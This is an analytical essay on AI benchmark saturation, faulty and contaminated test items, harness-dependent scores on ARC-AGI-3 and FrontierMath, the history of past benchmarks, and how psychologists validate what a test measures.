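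Some strengths make up for a missing ability only when a person helps. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles, when they get a text description of each puzzle instead of the image. The description makes up for weak vision, but someone has to write it, so an agent working alone would still struggle with a screen full of diagrams.

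Testing the system on whole tasks, with and without the substitute, can settle such disputes. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark provides one such comparison. It consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists carrying lessons from one level to the next among the abilities the games require. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9% with a custom setup that let it keep its reasoning between moves.

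So on these games, retained text was an almost perfect substitute for memory. The 37-point difference may also exaggerate how much the lack of memory hurt Astra's play. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark divides the number of moves a person needed by the number the system needed, then squares the result. A system that solved every level with 26% more moves than the human baseline would score about 63%. Astra's score without retained text could therefore reflect wasted moves, failed levels or both.

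A substitute can also contain the solution to a particular task. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one of the games with a hand-built support program, or harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the ability behind the first score came from the people who wrote the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, therefore keeps harnesses off its official leaderboard, though it expects the best ideas from them to be built into models, as step-by-step reasoning was.

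The games are also much simpler than most work. The benchmark's organisers told Live Science (*OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*) that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the puzzles are closed and deterministic. The games don't test memory over weeks either, which is where Hendrycks and colleagues expect long contexts to fail.

A fair way to test that prediction would be to have an AI system manage a client's affairs for three months, using any notes and search tools, and compare the finished work with that of a person in the same job. The tasks would have to be new to the people who built the tools. If the system's work was much worse because it lost track of what it had learned, the zero for memory storage would reflect a real gap in competence. If the work was as good, the zero would show only that the system differs from a person. That would be a reason to leave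 memory storage out of the total, which would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 63%.

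## What does it show when a benchmark is saturated?

A total score stops being useful for comparing systems once the leading ones all get about the same result, however the benchmark's designers weight its parts. People then call the benchmark saturated, and some conclude that AI systems have mastered the skill it tests. Whether the systems have mastered it depends on what they still get wrong and how they got the rest right.

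### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top systems' scores are near the observed ceiling and too close to tell apart statistically. If the scores are that close but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and it may start to separate systems again when a new kind of model arrives.

Their saturation index uses the best score on a leaderboard, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$:

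$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}},\qquad \text{index}=\exp(-R^2)$$

$R$ is the gap between the two scores divided by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that luck alone would typically produce. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error, and close to 0 when it is large. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. The effective number of items, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is by default the square root of the actual number, so 1,000 items count as about 32.

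Suppose two benchmarks have 1,000 items each, and three points separate first place from fifth on both:

| Best score | Fifth-best score | Standard error of the gap | $R$ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 6.2 points | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 25% | 22% | 10.7 points | 0.28 | 0.92 |

The index is higher for the benchmark on which even the best system fails three-quarters of the items. A score of 25% has more random error than a score of 95%, so the same three-point gap is weaker evidence of a real difference. A high index therefore shows that a benchmark no longer separates the top systems, not that they have mastered the skill.

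The definition of saturation requires scores near the ceiling, but the index doesn't measure this. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top system is always at the ceiling. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92, and its top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%. LiveBench has a higher index, 0.99, although its top scores are only about 79%. Its designers update it regularly to keep its questions out of training data, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as a case of stagnation.

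The square root also has a large effect on the index. If all 1,000 items were used, as is standard practice, the two indices in the table would fall to 0.0006 and 0.08. Akhtar and colleagues chose a smaller number because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. Using the full number changes the order of the benchmarks only a little (the rank correlation between the two versions is 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same band on a five-band scale from very low to very high. I therefore trust the index more for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

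### Which benchmarks saturate?

With the default settings, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks in the study had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9. Some of the 29 may have stagnated, as LiveBench did.

Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend alone wasn't statistically significant, but age and size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of the formula for the saturation index, in which more items mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index.

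Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks had higher saturation rates, but they were also older on average, so it is hard to say how much the experts' involvement helped.

Keeping the test data private did not clearly protect benchmarks from saturation, but only four of the 60 were private. If secrecy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, so a sample this small could easily miss a large benefit. Secrecy makes memorising the answers harder, but it would not be expected to prevent saturation altogether, because a system that really acquires the skill will do well on a private test too.

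Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news, because near-perfect scores on a valid test of a skill may mean that systems have mastered it. To find out whether they have, someone has to examine the test items. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and test items that had leaked into training data.

### Are the unsolved items hard or broken?

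Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 items have the wrong answer in the key, so that a correct response counts as an error. When systems score 50%, those five items make up a tenth of the failures. At 90% they make up half, and at 95% they may be the only failures left. As systems master the valid items, the broken ones make up a growing share of the failures. A plateau at 95% could therefore mean that systems have mastered every valid item, even if they seem to lack some last, hard ability.

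SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, is a real example. A system is given the code and a description of a bug, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the leading score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

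In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation` that the description didn't name, so a valid repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

Those percentages come to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every sound task and no faulty one would have scored at most 83.6%, less than three points above the leading score at the time. So most of the tasks the leading system failed could have been faulty. But OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The other 56 audited tasks may simply be hard.

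OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

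This time, broken tasks must also have added to the score. The sound tasks make up 73% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers', but the leading system had passed 80.3%, so at least 8 to 14 points of its score must have come from tasks that reviewers considered broken. Some of these tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Even if the system passed every one of those, it must also have passed some tasks with other faults, such as tests that require unstated details. It may have guessed or remembered those details, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

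### Errors at the frontier of human knowledge

The answers to very hard questions are also hard to check. FrontierMath's problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve, and mathematicians had vetted all of them. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third. After people checked the results, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%), all of which Epoch corrected or removed.

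If a third of the problems really had fatal errors, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67% on the old version of FrontierMath. Anyone who used the share of unsolved problems to measure what AI still couldn't do would have overestimated AI's limitations. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that the correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

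Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, has a further problem because its organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). They logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question. The models failed to answer about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers.

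A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes such a filter, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and 5% of them, or 3,500, had a wrong key. All of those would have passed, making up 27% of the 13,000 that passed. Human reviewers then had to catch them, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

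FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, one of the organisers, later did its own check and found an error rate of 18%.

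Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions with the help of outside experts. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the revisions only changed the explanation of an answer, which doesn't affect scores. To see what the other revisions did, they ran leading models on the text-only questions before and after correction:

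| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Questions with a corrected problem or answer, before | The same questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

Before correction, the faulty questions looked like some of the hardest in the benchmark. Afterwards, the models solved about half of them, slightly more than their average over the whole set. Overall scores rose about a quarter as much as scores on the corrected questions, which implies that about a quarter of the text-only questions had faults that affected the score.

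However, the correction removed only about 15% of GPT-5.2's failures, lowering its failure rate from 67% to 57%. Some of the remaining failures may still be due to faults in questions that Zhai and colleagues couldn't settle. In physics, engineering and the humanities, reviewers couldn't decide whether the answer was right for about two-thirds or more of the questions they hadn't accepted at once. The gains could also be slightly inflated because reviewers consulted models' answers when they checked and repaired questions, which may have tilted some corrections toward answers that models tend to give.

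None of the seven models with published results overtook another after the correction. This result and the report that FrontierMath's rankings changed little suggest that broken items distort estimates of how close systems are to mastery more than they distort comparisons between systems. A broken item that every system fails lowers all scores equally, so it doesn't change the ranking but makes the unsolved part of the benchmark look larger than it is.

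When strong systems repeatedly fail an item, there is good reason to have experts recheck it. If systems from different developers keep giving the same "wrong" answer, there is even more reason to suspect the answer key. But reviewers who check only failed items will miss items whose tests accept incorrect solutions, because those items count as solved.

### Did systems solve the items with the intended skill?

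A model can also solve a sound item without the skill the item is meant to test. The item or its answer may have appeared in the model's training data, which is called contamination. The test may also contain a shortcut, a feature that gives the answer away. Akhtar and colleagues cite research in which models answered some multiple-choice items correctly without reading the question.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified gives some measure of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible because of what their descriptions left out. In one task, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, and a prediction that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

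Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, as much as the leading score had risen in the previous six months. Memory may not explain the whole rise, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks and a few could have been lucky guesses. But a rise of that size near the top of this benchmark is no longer good evidence of better programming.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it helped their scores. OpenAI also competes with the other two developers, but the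 evidence against its own model is at least as strong.

The effect on a score depends on how hard the items are. Suppose a system has memorised a share $c$ of the items and solves the rest at its true success rate $p$. Its score is then

$$S=c+(1-c)\,p$$

If a system has memorised 40% of a benchmark's items, a true solve rate of 75% becomes a score of 85%, a gain of ten points. A true rate of 10% becomes 46%, a gain of 36 points. Memorising helps most on items that the system can't otherwise solve. Contamination can therefore make a system appear to have made a breakthrough on the hard part of a benchmark when its ability hasn't changed.

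Evaluators can check for this by writing new items of the same kind and difficulty. A system that scores 85% on the published items and 75% on the new ones would, by the formula, have memorised about 40% of the published ones. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam keep a private set of questions for such comparisons. A developer may still have access to a private set. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. That isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders can't rule it out from the scores.

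New items don't expose shortcuts if they have the same weakness as the old ones. A system that picks the right multiple-choice answer from the wording of the options will do just as well on a new set by the same authors. Evaluators can catch this by deleting the questions and leaving only the options. A system that relies on the questions should then score at chance. For coding tasks, evaluators can write stricter tests of the behaviour specified in the task description and run them on the solutions that passed. If many of those solutions fail, the benchmark was saturated before the systems could do the tasks.

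## What became of the unsolved parts of past benchmarks?

Anyone watching steady gains on the easy part of an old benchmark could have concluded that systems would soon solve the rest, or that they already had, or nearly had, the ability the benchmark was named for. Enough benchmarks have now run their course to compare both conclusions with what happened next.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

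Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. In a typical item, a program reads that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and must decide what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, so Levesque expected a program to need some common sense about objects and containers.

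In a public contest in 2016, the best program got 58% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, not much better than guessing. By 2019, language models trained on large numbers of similar sentences had passed 90%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023), two of whom had helped Levesque develop the challenge, reviewed its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* and judged that systems had beaten it without acquiring common sense.

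Results on WinoGrande, a larger set of similar items, support them. Its designers had filtered out many items that a model could solve from word associations. In 2019, the kind of model that scored 90% on the original challenge scored 79% on WinoGrande, while people scored 94%. A forecast in 2016 that machines would soon pass the original challenge would have been right, but passing didn't show what Levesque had hoped it would.

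### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet's first ARC-AGI benchmark, from 2019, has about 1,000 puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, recalls in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that deep learning did not come close to solving it for five years. Then OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024 began to make progress.

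ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. In testing, systems could consistently find and apply a single rule, or a very few rules that held for the whole grid, but they struggled when several rules interacted or when a rule changed with the context. That April, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), no leading model had passed 5% on the second version by late May. Kamradt puts the average person's score at 66%.

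The new hard part stayed mostly unsolved for little more than a year. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which ended in November, scored 24% on a private set of tasks, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, and 97.5% on the first version of the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 that November.

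Small teams also caught up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's competition and that the winner reached 91.25% with a system that can run offline. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, gives the same figures.

One cause was better reasoning models, and another was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it against the examples and revises it. ARC Prize named its review of 2025 after this method.

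Scores on the second version also rose faster than results on the first would have suggested. The one-parameter formula, with the difficulty gap estimated from o3's scores on both versions, predicts 52% for Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, but it scored 90.4%. Several later models score exactly 98.5% on the first version, and treating that as the highest achievable score raises the prediction only to about 71%. One possible reason is that developers were by then working on ARC-AGI-2 specifically.

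A high score on ARC puzzles doesn't require a generally capable system. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, very small by current standards, trained from scratch on only ARC data. It solved about 76% of the first version's public evaluation tasks, well above o3's 53%, though o3 was tested on a different set. The model can't hold a conversation or solve arithmetic problems, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

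### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 of FrontierMath consisted of 50 research-level problems that Epoch AI says can take experts weeks. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that autumn, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% by January. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro set the next record, at 38%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

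Faulty problems exaggerate the final jump. When Epoch AI revised the tier in June 2026, it corrected or removed all but 31 of the 50 problems. If all the problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved were among those 31, its score on sound problems was about 60%, compared with 38% on all 50. But the same adjustment would raise the launch score only to about 8%, so most of the rise over the 14 months is real.

Leaked problems don't seem to explain it either. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems used for testing. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but if the model had trained on the 28 available problems, it should have done better on them than on the others.

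New models solved the hard problems that older ones had failed to solve in repeated attempts. When GPT-5 was current, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many runs of several models and estimated that, even with enough attempts, they could solve less than 70 percent of the benchmark. Thirty-two runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison with web search, solved 14. The estimate may well have been right for those models, but it couldn't have shown what later models would solve.

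Scores on Epoch's next mathematics test start near zero again. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* uses 68 conjectures by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To get credit, a system must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

That gap differs from the one between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, because ordinary people could solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whereas nobody had solved these conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 652 open problems in Bloom's catalogue, from which Bloom picked the 68 for their interest and difficulty. A score of 3% leaves a great deal for AI to do, but it doesn't show that mathematicians can do anything Astra can't.

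A low score on a $300 budget doesn't rule out better results with more resources, either. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture in theoretical computer science. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Anthropic's proof passed three independently built proof checkers, but no full review by mathematicians was yet public. The two companies also chose which results to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom built a fixed set of problems because such demonstrations can't show how often AI fails.

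### ARC-AGI-3 under two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions, came out in March 2026. While it was in development, Kamradt told Scientific American that no AI had beaten even one level in internal tests. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best score under the standard test was 0.51% at launch and 7.8% in July, the latter by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in July, Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Astra reached 62.7% in September, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

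Astra scored 99.9% in a second set-up, the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this harness also condenses the conversation when it grows long, so that the model can reuse earlier work. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes.

The condensed conversation probably matters more than the hidden reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to keep, but it still scored 96.7% with the adapter, compared with 35.2% without it.

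Comparing scores from different set-ups makes progress look larger than it was. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW published the same comparison, then acknowledged and corrected the error in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

OpenAI had argued in July that the standard harness understated what Sol could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 7.8% with the 38.3% that OpenAI measured with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripling, which fits Sol's standard score of 13.3% on the public games better than its 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The 38.3% may therefore come from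 the public games and not be comparable with either the 7.8% or Opus 5's 30.2%. The settings clearly helped in one game, where Sol completed all six levels with them and no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

Chollet responded by accepting general-purpose settings that any customer can use, if developers report the settings and the cost. He rejected harnesses made for the benchmark. By his rule, the 99.9% for OpenAI's Astra is a fair measure of what the model can do in a good working environment, while the standard score is better for comparing developers. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon also scores higher with an adapter, at 97.5% compared with 49.8% without one.

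Zeng and colleagues built a purpose-built harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They report that Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness. ARC Prize hasn't verified the result, and Zeng's team reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. Even allowing for that, Sol had failed most of the benchmark in July and seems to have lacked little except a method, which people then supplied.

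By September, Astra was finding such methods itself. It invented a compact notation for tracking objects and plans, and when researchers let it run code, it wrote maze solvers and planners. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had predicted that people would still need fewer moves.

Less capable models still show the old pattern. In November, ARC Prize listed Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Argon's lead on ARC-AGI-2 is less than ten points, from which the one-parameter formula would predict that Argon scores about 6% on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 49.8% under the standard test. The formula fits ARC-AGI-3's games only loosely because their scoring accounts for efficiency, and ARC Prize doesn't state in its table which set-up Inkling used. Still,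 such a large error suggests that the games need something the grid puzzles hardly measure, and that models can gain it quickly.

### Driverless cars

In driving, the delay was much longer. Google began its driverless car project in 2009, aiming to complete ten 100-mile routes without a human taking over, and its cars had done so by the autumn of 2010. Rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, turned out to be harder than ordinary driving.

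A thousand good miles were weak evidence. If a car met a situation it couldn't handle once every 10,000 miles on average, it would have about a 90% chance of completing all ten routes without meeting one. A fleet of these cars driving a million miles a week would meet about a hundred such situations a week.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, didn't open rides without a safety driver to the general public until October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. Its rival Cruise lost its California permit in 2023. Another vehicle had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her while trying to pull over. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

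By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several large American cities without drivers, but unusual situations still caused trouble. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco that December, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and the number of requests caused delays. In the same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

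Progress in driving tends to be slower than on the benchmarks, partly because a car that fails on the road can kill someone, while a puzzle solver can fail thousands of times in private. But many of the jobs people hope to give AI agents carry similar risks, so driving may be a better guide to them than the benchmarks where progress was fast.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Early result | Later result | Time between | Main change | What came next |
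|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 58% (2016) | over 90% (2019) | 3 years | Language models trained on similar sentences | 79% on WinoGrande (2019) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Little progress by deep learning (from 2019) | 53% (April 2025), 97.5% (July 2026) | About 5 years of little progress, then under 2 | Reasoning models | 3% on ARC-AGI-2 for o3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Under 5% (May 2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) | 14 months | Reasoning models and refinement loops | 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 for the same model |
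| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) | 14 months | Newer reasoning models | 3% on open Erdős problems |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September), 81.2% (December) | 9 months so far | Stronger models | ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027 |
| Driverless cars | Ten 100-mile routes (2010) | Public rides without a driver (2020) | 10 years | Years of testing and engineering | Cars stopped by dark traffic lights (December 2025) |

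The forecast that systems would solve the unsolved part was largely right for every benchmark here. But a high score was poor evidence that systems had the ability being tested, because WinoGrande, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 each revealed a weakness that the previous test had missed. Systems later overcame much of each weakness.

The waits also seem to be getting shorter, but six cases with different starting and end points are too few to establish a trend. The developers of ARC-AGI-3's best performers had far more computing power than anyone had in 2019, and nobody knows how long that growth will continue.

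### Which cases enter the record?

A new test's low initial scores partly reflect how its designers chose the items. ARC Prize wanted ARC-AGI-2 to consist of tasks that people can do but that are "still out of reach for AI", and dropped any candidate task that fewer than two people solved. It therefore intended AI to score low at launch. Those scores show that such tasks exist, but not that they are common.

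Suppose people can do 1,000 kinds of task and AI systems fail at 100 of them. Designers build a benchmark from those 100, so systems score 0% at first. A year later, systems can do 90 of the 100. The designers retire the benchmark and build a new one from the remaining 10, and systems score 0% again, even though they now fail at only 1% of the tasks people can do, down from 10%.

Now suppose systems at first fail 900 of the 1,000 tasks. The designers use 100 of these for the first benchmark, systems learn 90 of them, and the designers pick another 100 from the 810 that are left. The published scores are again 0%, 90% and 0%, but this time systems still fail at 81% of what people can do. Designers can therefore keep building benchmarks that systems fail at first, whether the systems can do almost everything people can or very little of it.

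Selective coverage also distorts the record. Suppose 50 of 100 hard parts are solved within two years. If writers cover 80% of the solved parts and 20% of the unsolved ones, readers will hear about 40 that were solved and 10 that weren't, and conclude that 80% get solved. A writer who prefers to cover unsolved problems could give the opposite impression from the same 100 parts. People may also stop using benchmarks on which nobody makes progress, so no later results are recorded.

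Developers also work towards tests they know about. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025) summarises an ARC Prize analysis, which reported that some models used the correct ARC colour scheme when nobody had mentioned it, a sign that they had trained on ARC data. Training on the public examples isn't cheating, and the private puzzles are new, but this preparation makes high scores on a famous benchmark weaker evidence about obscure tasks that developers have little incentive to work on, such as the paperwork of a small shipping firm.

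The falls aren't independent events, either. ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 all gave way to reasoning models and their successors. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of another success after $k$ successes in a row as

$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every success rate was equally likely beforehand. If the four past obstacles were overcome independently, the rule gives an 83% chance that the next one will be too. If all four count as a single event, the chance is 67%. Neither figure is a serious forecast, but the difference shows how much the strength of the record depends on whether reasoning models were one lucky advance or an example of how obstacles are usually overcome.

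### Were the doubters wrong?

One reading of this history appears in the title of a LessWrong post, *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs. People used to gloat about that. Remember?* In July 2026, when the best ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%, the essayist Alberto remarked with some irony in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would have the benchmark saturated by the end of the year. Alberto also called the score terribly low for games that people find reasonably easy. The benchmark was saturated within two months if the adapter counts. Under the standard harness, the best score was still about 19 points short in December.

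By one of Kamradt's definitions, however, AGI will have arrived only when nobody can find problems that people can do and AI cannot. Each new ARC benchmark contained such problems, so a high score on an older one could not show that AGI had arrived. In September, ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Someone who cited ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 as proof that models weren't yet general was right, but would have been wrong to add that the puzzles would stay unsolved for many years. Papert's old complaint about Dreyfus applies here, since saying that a limit exists is of little use without saying where it is. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* relays Ethan Mollick's description of Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", which is compatible with both views.

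The disagreement is over whether new gaps are running out. The latest tests provide some evidence that they are, at least for short puzzles on a screen. FrontierMath Erdős requires results that no mathematician has found, and Faisal says ARC-AGI-4 will require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. If most people can't do ARC-AGI-4's tasks, a low AI score won't meet Kamradt's condition. Evidence against this view comes from METR, whose staff design AI evaluations as part of their ordinary work and found none of the models' attempts useful.

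To help settle this, designers of a new benchmark could draw candidate tasks from a fixed description of what people do, test current systems on all of them before filtering, and report the share that the systems fail. In the two imaginary histories above, that share would have fallen from 10% to 1% in one and only from 90% to 81% in the other, even though the benchmark scores were identical.

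## How can a claim of general competence be validated?

When language models passed the Winograd Schema Challenge without common sense, people disputed what a high score meant, though not whether the individual answers were correct. Psychologists had already faced this problem with tests of intelligence and personality, and in the 1950s they worked out how to show that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

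### When no single standard will do

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes four kinds of validity. Two of them compare the score with a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester wants to know. For example, a test of manipulating blocks is useful to an employer if its scores predict job performance, even if the employer doesn't care about that skill itself. Psychologists call this predictive validity if the criterion is measured after the test, and concurrent validity if it is measured at about the same time. A test has content validity if its items are a systematic sample from a defined set of tasks, as when a teacher draws a spelling test at random from the year's word list. Construct validity matters when neither a criterion nor a set of tasks fully defines the quality being tested.

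General competence includes tasks that nobody has listed, so nobody can draw a random sample of them, and no single outcome settles whether a system has it. Jo and Wilson contrast general-purpose models with an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Evaluators know what to measure in the algorithm, because a capable one finds the disease in people who have it and raises few false alarms among the patients it will be used on. They have no such definition of capability for a general-purpose language model.

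Cronbach and Meehl propose defining a quality by the laws that connect it to other things. They call these laws a nomological network. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety also has to address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. If it measured ambition, scores should also rise with students' career aims. If scores are unrelated to career aims but agree with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, the anxiety explanation gains support.

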